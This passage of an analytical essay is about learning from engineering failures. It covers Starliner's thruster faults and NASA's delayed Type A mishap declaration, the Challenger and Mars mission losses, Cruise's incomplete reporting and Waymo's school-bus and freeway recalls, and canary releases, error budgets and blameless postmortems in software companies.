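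The uncrewed flights revealed thruster problems before anyone was aboard, as such flights are meant to, but NASA and Boeing then failed to find the cause. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of the earlier problems had often stopped before finding the direct cause, applied a fix anyway, or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". He added that they had sometimes named the wrong cause.

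They also had evidence from ground tests before the 2019 flight that the thrusters could get hotter than the limits of their qualification testing. Such testing exposes a part to conditions at least as harsh as those it will meet in use. NASA nevertheless accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) describes other gaps of this kind that the investigators found. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked, most probably because the oxidiser attacked their seals. The propulsion system was supposed to survive any two faults during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit, but it could not. This flaw dated from early in the design, and nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

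The investigators found three root causes, all organisational. NASA's hands-off contract had left the agency knowing too little about the capsule to certify it. Boeing had not made sure that the separate systems worked together within their limits. And NASA's programme office wanted two working suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. The contract can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX built Crew Dragon under the same kind of contract and has carried crews regularly since. NASA's lack of knowledge probably mattered most where the supplier's own engineering was weak, because nobody else was in a position to notice the problems.

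The team interviewed 66 people. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, which recalls Brundage's worry about where the burden of proof lies in AI. One compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". The schedule made this worse, because the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch, and staff seldom had time for a slow investigation.

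NASA's wish for two suppliers led it to accept a capsule it should have questioned, but it also meant that Crew Dragon was available to bring the astronauts home.

### A mishap that took 20 months to declare

NASA calls its most serious class of accident a Type A mishap. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) gives the criteria: direct costs of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner departed from controlled flight on its way to the station, and Isaacman put the cost at about a hundred times the $2 million threshold. But NASA did not declare a Type A mishap until 19 February 2026, when it released the investigation report.

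Isaacman said concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the delay in declaring a Type A mishap, according to Space.com's *'We almost did have a really terrible day.' NASA now says Boeing's 1st Starliner astronaut flight was a 'Type A mishap'* (2026). Such a mishap requires an independent investigation, which NASA did not set up until February 2025, eight months after the launch. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said an early declaration would have greatly improved communication about who had the authority to decide on the crew's return.

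The FAA decides what counts as a mishap, so identifying Starship's failures did not depend on SpaceX admitting to them. The FAA ruled on the May 2026 flight within five days. NASA, by contrast, was judging its own mission and had a stake in the answer. An operator can lead a good investigation, but someone else should decide whether one is needed.

NASA's eventual report is credible because it blames NASA itself, which commissioned it. Isaacman's comments call for more caution, because he took office in December 2025 and was criticising his predecessors, and he has twice flown on Crew Dragon, Starliner's rival. However, the investigators had finished their report the month before he arrived. NASA blacked out many technical details, partly at Boeing's request, so other engineers can learn more from the report about organisational failures than about technical ones.

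By October 2026 Boeing had added heat barriers, parts that carry heat away, and software that fires the thrusters less often. These changes lowered thruster temperatures by around 100°F (about 55°C) in ground tests. Boeing is also redesigning the valves. Starliner's next flight, now scheduled for January 2027, will carry only cargo. NASA will not put astronauts aboard until 2028, and expects to pay another $359 million for upgrades and for certifying a new rocket, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

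### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how competent people come to accept such warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings at all, but engineers had found damaged rings after flights as early as 1981.

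Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Every safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Managers had followed the procedures for accepting a risk, which made the process hard to see from inside, and Vaughan did not think they had knowingly broken the rules. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found much the same history with foam that had been hitting the vehicle for years.

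Starliner's thrusters fit this description well. They malfunctioned, the capsule got home, and the programme came to accept the malfunction as a known problem. One objection to Vaughan's idea is that it's much easier to apply in hindsight. Every complex vehicle comes back with small surprises, and an agency that grounded it for each one would never fly. A surprise is tolerable when engineers can explain it, because they then have some idea of how bad it could get.

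SpaceX designed Starship to fly with an engine or two out, so losing one is within the plan. But the shuttle's joint also had a backup, a second ring, which reassured engineers. When heat had eaten a third of the way through a ring, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong, not that there was a margin. Spare engines, like the second ring, give only limited protection. They cover a random failure, but if one cause disables several engines together, as in May 2026, the spares may fail too.

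### Faster, better, cheaper

NASA tried its own deploy-fast approach in the 1990s. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted many small robotic missions instead of a few huge ones, under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper". He argued that NASA could accept losing some missions if it flew often enough.

Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer, reviewed the programme in 2010 and counted 16 missions, of which ten succeeded and six failed. The successes included Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars in 1997. He estimated that all 16 together cost less than Cassini, a single large mission to Saturn. On those figures the programme was good value, and Ward argued that NASA had been wrong to abandon it. But four of the failures came in 1999, and two of those, both at Mars, turned opinion against the programme.

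Mars Climate Orbiter reached the planet that September. Software from its builder, Lockheed Martin, reported the push from the thrusters in pound-force seconds, while NASA's navigators assumed newton seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton seconds. The error accumulated over months of small corrections, and the spacecraft passed about 57 km above the surface instead of the planned 226 km, too low to survive. Navigators had noticed during the journey that the figures didn't quite agree, but they raised it informally and nobody filed the report that would have required someone to find the cause.

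NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December. Investigators thought the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably tripped the landing sensors, so that the software registered a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres up. A ground test could have revealed this, but technicians wired the sensors wrongly for the first test and did not repeat it in full after correcting the wiring. Nobody can confirm the explanation because NASA had saved money by leaving out the equipment to send measurements during the descent. A review team under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, concluded that the two missions were underfunded by at least 30 per cent.

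Mars Polar Lander was already on its way to Mars when Mars Climate Orbiter was lost. The lander's team had ten weeks to learn from the loss and used them to check the navigation, but the lander had a different fault. Any quick series of releases carries this risk, because the next may go out before anyone understands what went wrong with the last. Engineers later rebuilt a sister craft, found and corrected further flaws in the design, and landed it on Mars in 2008 as Phoenix.

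### When a failed flight teaches something

These programmes suggest that a flight failure is productive only if nobody is aboard, bystanders are out of the way, and engineers find the cause before the next flight.

The first two conditions limit the harm from a failure to the programme itself. The cheap Mars missions met both, since a lander that crashes on Mars hurts nobody. Starship has always met the first, but in early 2025 it met the second only partly, because controllers cleared some of the airspace only after the explosions. Starliner's two uncrewed flights met both conditions. Its crewed flight could not meet the first, so it needed much stronger evidence beforehand.

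The third requirement, finding the cause, makes a failure useful, and it's the one organisations most easily neglect. NASA had no measurements from the polar lander's descent, so it could only give a probable explanation for the loss. With Starliner it had measurements and time, and still flew a crew without knowing why the thrusters had failed. A cause counts as found when engineers can reproduce the failure, or at least predict where else it will appear, and can show that the repair removes it. The problem's absence on later flights is much weaker evidence, since a fault that depends on heat or chance can easily fail to appear on a given flight.

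Finding the cause of a failure prevents only a repeat of that failure, as Starship's eighth flight showed, so the first two requirements have to hold on every flight, including the one right after a successful repair. A programme has begun to drift when it relaxes them because recent flights have gone well, or when its engineers describe a recurring fault mainly by how often they have survived it.

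### What a short series cannot prove

Starship's ship reached space under control on all six flights from August 2025 to November 2026. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, that record is consistent with a risk as high as about 39 per cent per flight of losing the ship on the way up. For version 3 alone, which flew four of the six, the limit is 53 per cent. The true risks are probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes mostly from ground tests and measurements from inside the engines rather than from the run of successes.

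Longer series still leave considerable uncertainty. Ten of the 16 missions succeeded, a rate of 63 per cent, but with so few missions the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35 to 85 per cent. NASA may have cut costs too far by 1999, when four missions failed, or the failures may have been partly bad luck. Young's finding about money, which came from examining the projects rather than counting them, makes the first explanation more likely.

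The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. By the same calculation, that record ruled out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Feynman found that some NASA managers had put the risk at one in 100,000, while working engineers thought it nearer one in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure from flights alone.

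## Crash reports and software recalls in driverless cars

Driverless taxis make far more trips than Starship makes flights. Waymo's were covering about two million miles a week by October 2025, so their regulator should be able to count failures instead of studying them one at a time. But it can count only reported failures, and US reporting rules leave out some important ones.

### What companies have to report

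In the US, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no agency approves a new car before sale the way the FAA approves an airliner. The standards contain little about how a computer should drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, mostly learns about driving software once it is on the road.

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under a standing order, which now applies to 106 companies. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, where a person must keep watching the road. Under the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within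 five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and less serious crashes must be reported by the middle of the following month. An allegation is enough to trigger the duty, so a company that reads about a crash in a newspaper can't wait to verify the story before reporting it. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

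In June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes. It explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days, and that companies usually got in touch directly after a serious crash. The agency also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly reports confirming that a company had nothing to report. Companies no longer report most crashes in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage. These changes save work without losing much that an investigator would want, but they also mean that a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence that the cars became safer.

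The order's most important limit is its definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact. If a driverless car runs a red light without hitting anything, the company need not report it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) rejects, for now, proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent checks of the reports. The agency said that near misses would add to the reporting burden, that it can ask for mileage when it investigates, and that checking reports first would delay them. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and may reconsider the proposals.

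The last two reasons are fairly good. The first is weaker, because driverless cars record their drives in great detail and a company could count some kinds of near miss automatically. NHTSA can still investigate events that involve no crash, but it has to hear about them from someone else.

### Recalling software

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA and repair them free of charge. NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so the duty covers a fault in the code. In an ordinary recall, owners get a letter asking them to take the car to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can put new software on every car within a couple of weeks.

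Repairs are therefore much faster and often come before the recall. In 2025 Waymo recalled software that had let its cars hit gates and chains. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, the recall covered only versions that the release of 7 November 2024 had already replaced.

A software recall puts on public record a description of the defect and the company's statement that it has fixed it. NHTSA doesn't test the remedy before the company installs it. If failures continue, the agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate, which may lead to another recall.

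### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

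Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a stopped car blocks traffic. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not recognise that someone was under the car. Engineers hired to examine the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. The next day its staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. They planned to play a video of the whole event without describing it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it by then. Cruise had also told reporters that its car braked hard after the other driver hit the woman, and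 it did not correct that account when it learned about the dragging.

The DMV said it heard about the dragging from another agency and then asked Cruise for the full footage. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

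Cruise estimated that without the software change, a similarly dangerous collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so it had little chance of finding the fault from its own driving record.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. A firm paid by Cruise might be expected to reach that conclusion, although the rest of its report was harsh. The government's later cases were about Cruise's written reports, because its first filings under the standing order had described the crash without mentioning the dragging. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted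 to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxis in December.

Cruise noticed the failure almost immediately, but the agency that could limit public exposure did not get the facts, and the cars stayed on the road for another three weeks. A stricter deadline would not have helped, because the one-day rule was already in force and Cruise filed on time.

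The fines were tiny compared with what General Motors had spent. The DMV's suspension damaged the business far more, and it probably gave other companies a better reason to tell regulators everything.

### A courtesy rule and a stopped school bus

Cruise's failure injured someone and so fell under the standing order. Waymo's trouble with school buses did not, because its cars hit nobody.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car waiting for a school bus could then determine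 that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The rule against blocking buses was older than the release and had not caused this before. The improvement to prediction made that rule dangerous, which is the kind of side effect that Littlewood and Strigini warned about.

On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

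Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an urgent update, which reached all the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. It reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November.

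According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the August release, so rolling back to the previous version in October should have removed it. Waymo wrote a new fix instead. It may have had good reasons, since a rollback would also have removed any other improvements in the August release. But the cars kept the fault for at least several days after the engineers understood it.

### Violations after the fix

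The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of incidents, and in November its lawyer wrote to Waymo about 19 since the start of the school year. The Robot Report noted that in one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were catching buses.

The letter, which School Bus Fleet quoted, says five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo began installing the update that day, so some of the five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it. The letter also reached the regulator, NHTSA, whose head of defect investigations asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would suspend driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

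Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service. The school district had counted 20 illegal passes by then, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

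The best-documented of the later cases happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a wide street. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

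The software had stopped and sent the right question to a person, who gave the wrong answer, so this was a different fault from the one Waymo had recalled. The danger to a child crossing the road was the same, but a fix aimed at the courtesy rule could not have prevented this error. Waymo had repaired one cause of the behaviour, while the district was counting every instance of it. Other cases may have had other causes, and the NTSB has not yet published its conclusions. It has since added a violation on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

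On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the recall remedy was complete. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

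A majority of incidents could come after the fix even if it reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer. The fault was on the road for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete, and about 35 more passed before the query. If incidents had continued throughout, a fix that cut the weekly rate by 70 per cent would still have left more incidents after it than before.

But Waymo's statement makes that reading harder to defend. If the incidents stopped in March, the later ones fell within about 15 school weeks. They could outnumber the earlier ones only if the weekly rate fell by no more than about 40 per cent, ignoring any growth in the fleet. *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, by Koopman, the safety researcher who asked who bears the risk, had already judged that the recall failed to fully address the problem. The numbers so far support that judgement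 for the first months after the fix. Later updates may have done better, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA has the figures to check.

### Who noticed

According to Waymo, its own field monitoring detected the first known event, which also occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause within weeks. But a news report prompted the federal investigation, and a school district documented the violations that continued after the fix.

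The district could do this because its buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, which it uses to fine human drivers. Nobody had installed the cameras to supervise driverless cars, and a district without them would have had only reports from bus drivers and parents. There was no equivalent camera when a Waymo entered a closed freeway lane.

The January event shows why a company may have trouble finding such failures itself. The car's record would contain a question about the bus's signals and a clear answer that none were active. A reviewer or program that trusted the answer would have counted the drive as correct. Littlewood and Strigini's test oracle raises the same problem, because a check can't catch an error it shares with what it checks. The bus camera was useful because it had no connection to Waymo's software or staff.

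Self-monitoring also leaves the company to decide what its findings mean. Before choosing a recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That was reasonable, since people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in Austin. But the district's police told reporters that about 98 per cent of drivers fined for this never got a second ticket. Comparing one driver with a fleet is unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses. Still, the district had some reason to expect more of Waymo, because every car gets the same correction and one mistake should be enough to prevent repeats.

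### Remedies that need a second look

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla updated the cars' software over the internet, adding warnings and other controls. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. In April 2024 it opened a recall query into the update because cars that had it were still crashing. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could then switch that part off.

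Tesla's remedy depended on the behaviour of drivers, which no update can control. Waymo's cars had no drivers, and the company could be certain that every car had the new software, but that didn't establish that the software worked. A recall filing records how many vehicles received the remedy. That measure makes sense for a new brake hose, but for software that drives, it is more important to know how often the failure happens afterwards, which the filing doesn't record.

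Getting that number requires counting stopped school buses as well as violations. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 stopped buses a week, three weeks without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three, that the cars pass fewer than 1 bus in 1,000. Waymo filed its recall about three weeks after finishing the update. It said the fix had passed validation but did not describe the tests or give a rate.

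Waymo's freeway recalls had a similar history. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past signs and into closed construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered 3,871 vehicles and attributed the behaviour to software that missed the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. All the driverless cars had new software by 29 June.

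In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had separately entered construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then filed another recall, after 11 events in which its cars entered closed lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways for now. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, but it was the second fault in a year to reappear in much the same form after the company had reported a remedy.

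A company that isn't sure of its fix can still limit exposure to the hazard. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads had a high risk of flooding.

| Fault | First event in Waymo's filing | Limit on driving | Software fix on all cars |
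|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo declined to suspend service at school times | 17 November 2025 |
| Entering floodwater on fast roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Waymo loses little business by avoiding a few flooded roads, whereas staying off a city's streets when children travel to and from school would have meant losing part of the rush hour every school day. Waymo could also point out that none of its cars had hit a child at a bus stop. But the restriction would have been temporary and easy to reverse, and it would have reduced violations whatever their cause, including causes Waymo had not yet found.

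### Waymo's crash rates

Despite these failures, a large body of evidence indicates that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published the most detailed comparison, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The last figure is based on very few crashes, so it has a wide margin of error.

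To compare Waymo with human drivers under similar conditions, the researchers divided the crashes Waymo reported under the standing order by the miles it drove. For human drivers, they used police records and mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways and vehicles such as heavy lorries. They also adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives most, because a busy centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb.

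Insurance claims give similar results. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. One advantage of using claims is that people outside the company have a financial reason to file them.

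Waymo took part in both studies, but this matters less because the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the comparison. The human crash rate is less certain because many people never report minor crashes to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries go unreported. The researchers have to correct for this, and a larger correction makes Waymo look better. Underreporting is a much smaller problem for crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo also did far better than people on those.

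The average human driver is also a fairly weak benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars without automatic braking. A sober, attentive person in a new car would come closer to Waymo's rate. That comparison matters to someone choosing between a Waymo and their own careful driving, but a city deciding whether to allow the taxis should compare them with the drivers already on its roads.

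Death rates remain hard to compare. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies to a fleet with no deaths, but Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but human death rates also include crashes that the driver could not have avoided, so excluding such deaths from only one side would bias the comparison.

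The studies' most serious limit is that they average over software versions and kinds of road. Those 56.7 million miles came from many releases, all older than the August 2025 release that gave the whole fleet a new fault. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so no one could have predicted the trouble with closed lanes from a record made on city streets. A good long-run average suggests that the company's methods usually produce safe software, but it can't guarantee that the next release is free of faults.

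### Safer on average, with a repeated fault

The crash rates are compatible with the school bus violations because a crash rate does not count violations that cause no crash. From late September to mid-November 2025, Waymo's cars drove roughly 14 million miles and received 12 citations linked to the recalled fault, about one for every 1.2 million miles. None of those events was a crash, so the fault added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, and even perfect crash data would not have revealed it.

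The fault could still have killed a child, though only in the rare case that the child stepped out just as the car moved and the car's other safeguards failed. Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect people and brake for them while passing a bus, which makes such a death less likely. But the chance of one grows each time the fault recurs. Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, and a fault that had not been properly fixed would then occur about five times as often.

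Human drivers make many different mistakes, mostly independently of one another. A driverless fleet makes fewer, but every car is liable to make the same software mistake in the same situation. The average crash rate is the right evidence for deciding whether such a fleet should be on the road, and it currently favours Waymo strongly. However, it is poor evidence that the company has repaired a particular fault, and it does not justify leaving a known one in place. If Waymo had kept its cars away from school buses for a few months, their safety advantage over human drivers would have been the same everywhere else.

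The federal government may eventually set a standard for how driverless cars behave on the road. It was working on such safety requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A rule about school buses would give investigators a standard for testing a new release before it reached the whole fleet, instead of having to wait for violations as they do now. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's remedy 354 days after the company finished installing it, by which time a new school year had begun in Austin.

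## Release experiments, postmortems and surveys in software companies

Unlike Waymo's regulator, a web company can often tell within an hour whether an update has worked, because it can run the old and new versions at the same time, assign users to them at random and count the failures in each group.

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, wrote that Google's reliability engineers had seen many releases cause outages and now assume that any new one may contain a bug. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, says that changes to programs or their settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Google still recommends releasing often, because frequent releases can be smaller. A small release contains few changes, so engineers have fewer possible causes to check when something breaks and can undo the release more easily.

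### Automated tests and silent running

When an engineer at the web shop changes the payment page, computers first build the new version and test it. Some tests check a single calculation, such as whether a 10 per cent discount turns £20 into £18. Others make whole purchases on a copy of the shop, or simulate many customers at once to see whether it slows down. If a test fails, the computers block the change.

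These tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the test copy never exactly matches the live system. Some of the riskiest code is also the hardest to test. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real customers, and engineers who avoid that risk leave part of the system untested.

A company can get closer to real conditions by running the new version silently beside the old one. Each request goes to both, but customers see only the old version's answer, and engineers compare the two. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Governed Capability Evolution* on a simulated robot arm that went through six rounds of software upgrades. Silent running exposed 40 per cent of the faults that isolated tests had missed. The robot arm completed 72.9 per cent of tasks when every upgrade was installed unchecked and 67.4 per cent with the full set of checks,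 but by the last round 60 per cent of the unchecked installations were unsafe, compared with none of the checked ones. The researchers designed the upgrade scenarios themselves, so real robots could give quite different figures.

Silent running works poorly when an answer affects what happens next. If the new payment page is confusing, customers may give up, but engineers won't find out until customers see it. In a chatbot conversation, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so engineers can't see how the user would have replied to the new version.

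### Comparing a small group with everyone else

The shop then gives the new page to a small share of real customers. Engineers call this first stage of a gradual release a canary. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20 per cent of the requests it handles. If only 5 per cent of users get it, 1 per cent of all requests fail. That protects users but makes the fault harder to see, so engineers have to count failures separately for each version.

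Suppose the old page fails once in 1,000 payments and the new one handles 100,000 payments. If the new page is no worse, about 100 payments should fail, and the count will rarely differ from 100 by more than 20 by chance. A count of 150 is therefore strong evidence of a fault. After only 1,000 payments, the shop would expect one failure, and two would be very weak evidence of a fault.

Comparing more measures makes false alarms more likely, and engineers who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. If engineers compare 12 unrelated measures and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, a good release has a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Google suggests choosing at most about a dozen measures, those closest to what users notice, and using only the clearest, such as crashes, in the first small stage.

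The two groups also have to be measured at the same time. If the shop replaces the page for everybody on Monday and compares Monday with Sunday, it may be measuring the difference between weekday and weekend shoppers. The stage has to be short enough to fit the release schedule. A team that releases 20 times a day can't watch each version for a week, and Google strongly advises against testing several versions at once because their effects get mixed up. A faster schedule therefore limits which faults a team can find, even if it has many users.

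Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those its users would notice. That is a worthwhile gain for little effort, though the estimate is Waze's own and the other three-quarters of incidents need other safeguards.

### Rollback and error budgets

If the new version does clearly worse, software can restore the old one without waiting for a person. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system at Google that automatically compares the old and new versions. The release can then continue, be rolled back or wait for an engineer. Some companies keep two complete copies of a service so that they can switch back at once, which takes twice the equipment.

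Rollback is easiest when each piece of work is short and separate. A web request finishes in seconds, but a robot may be halfway through lifting something when its software changes. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases where an upgrade went wrong after activation.

Google also limits how much failure a team may cause before it has to stop releasing. Suppose the shop promises that 99.9 per cent of payments will go through over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is its error budget, equal to about 43 minutes of complete failure. A release that fails 20 per cent of payments for everyone would use up the budget in 3.6 hours. If the same release reached only 5 per cent of customers, it would take three days to do so. Once the budget is gone, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Google's published example policy applies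 the rule over four weeks and exempts only the most urgent repairs and security fixes.

The budget also shows how much risk a team can take. If the shop's actual success rate is 99.95 per cent, it could test even completely broken versions on 0.05 per cent of its traffic all month and still keep its promise.

With an error budget, a company decides in advance when to stop releasing, instead of arguing about it under pressure. Releases stop once past failures reach the agreed limit, so nobody has to prove that the next one is dangerous. The movers in Florida similarly stopped because of an agreed limit on twisting. But the company sets its own target and can loosen it. The budget also treats all failures as equivalent, which is reasonable for declined payments but not for leaked medical records. Google notes that its calculation leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

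### Postmortems that do not assign blame

Under the same example policy, a team has to write a postmortem if one incident uses more than a fifth of its four-week budget. Google asks that postmortems be blameless, an idea that comes from medicine and aviation. The writers assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for what let an ordinary mistake do so much damage.

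Suppose an engineer deletes the shop's live database, believing it to be a test copy. If reviewers look for someone to blame, the postmortem will probably end with a warning to be careful. In a blameless postmortem, they might find that the two databases had nearly identical names and that the delete command required no confirmation. Fixing those problems also helps protect the shop from the same mistake by other engineers. People also report mistakes and near misses more readily if they don't expect punishment, which helps the organisation notice failures sooner.

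Some failures come from a manager's decision to save money or time, and the method can leave out that decision when an account names only technical causes.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

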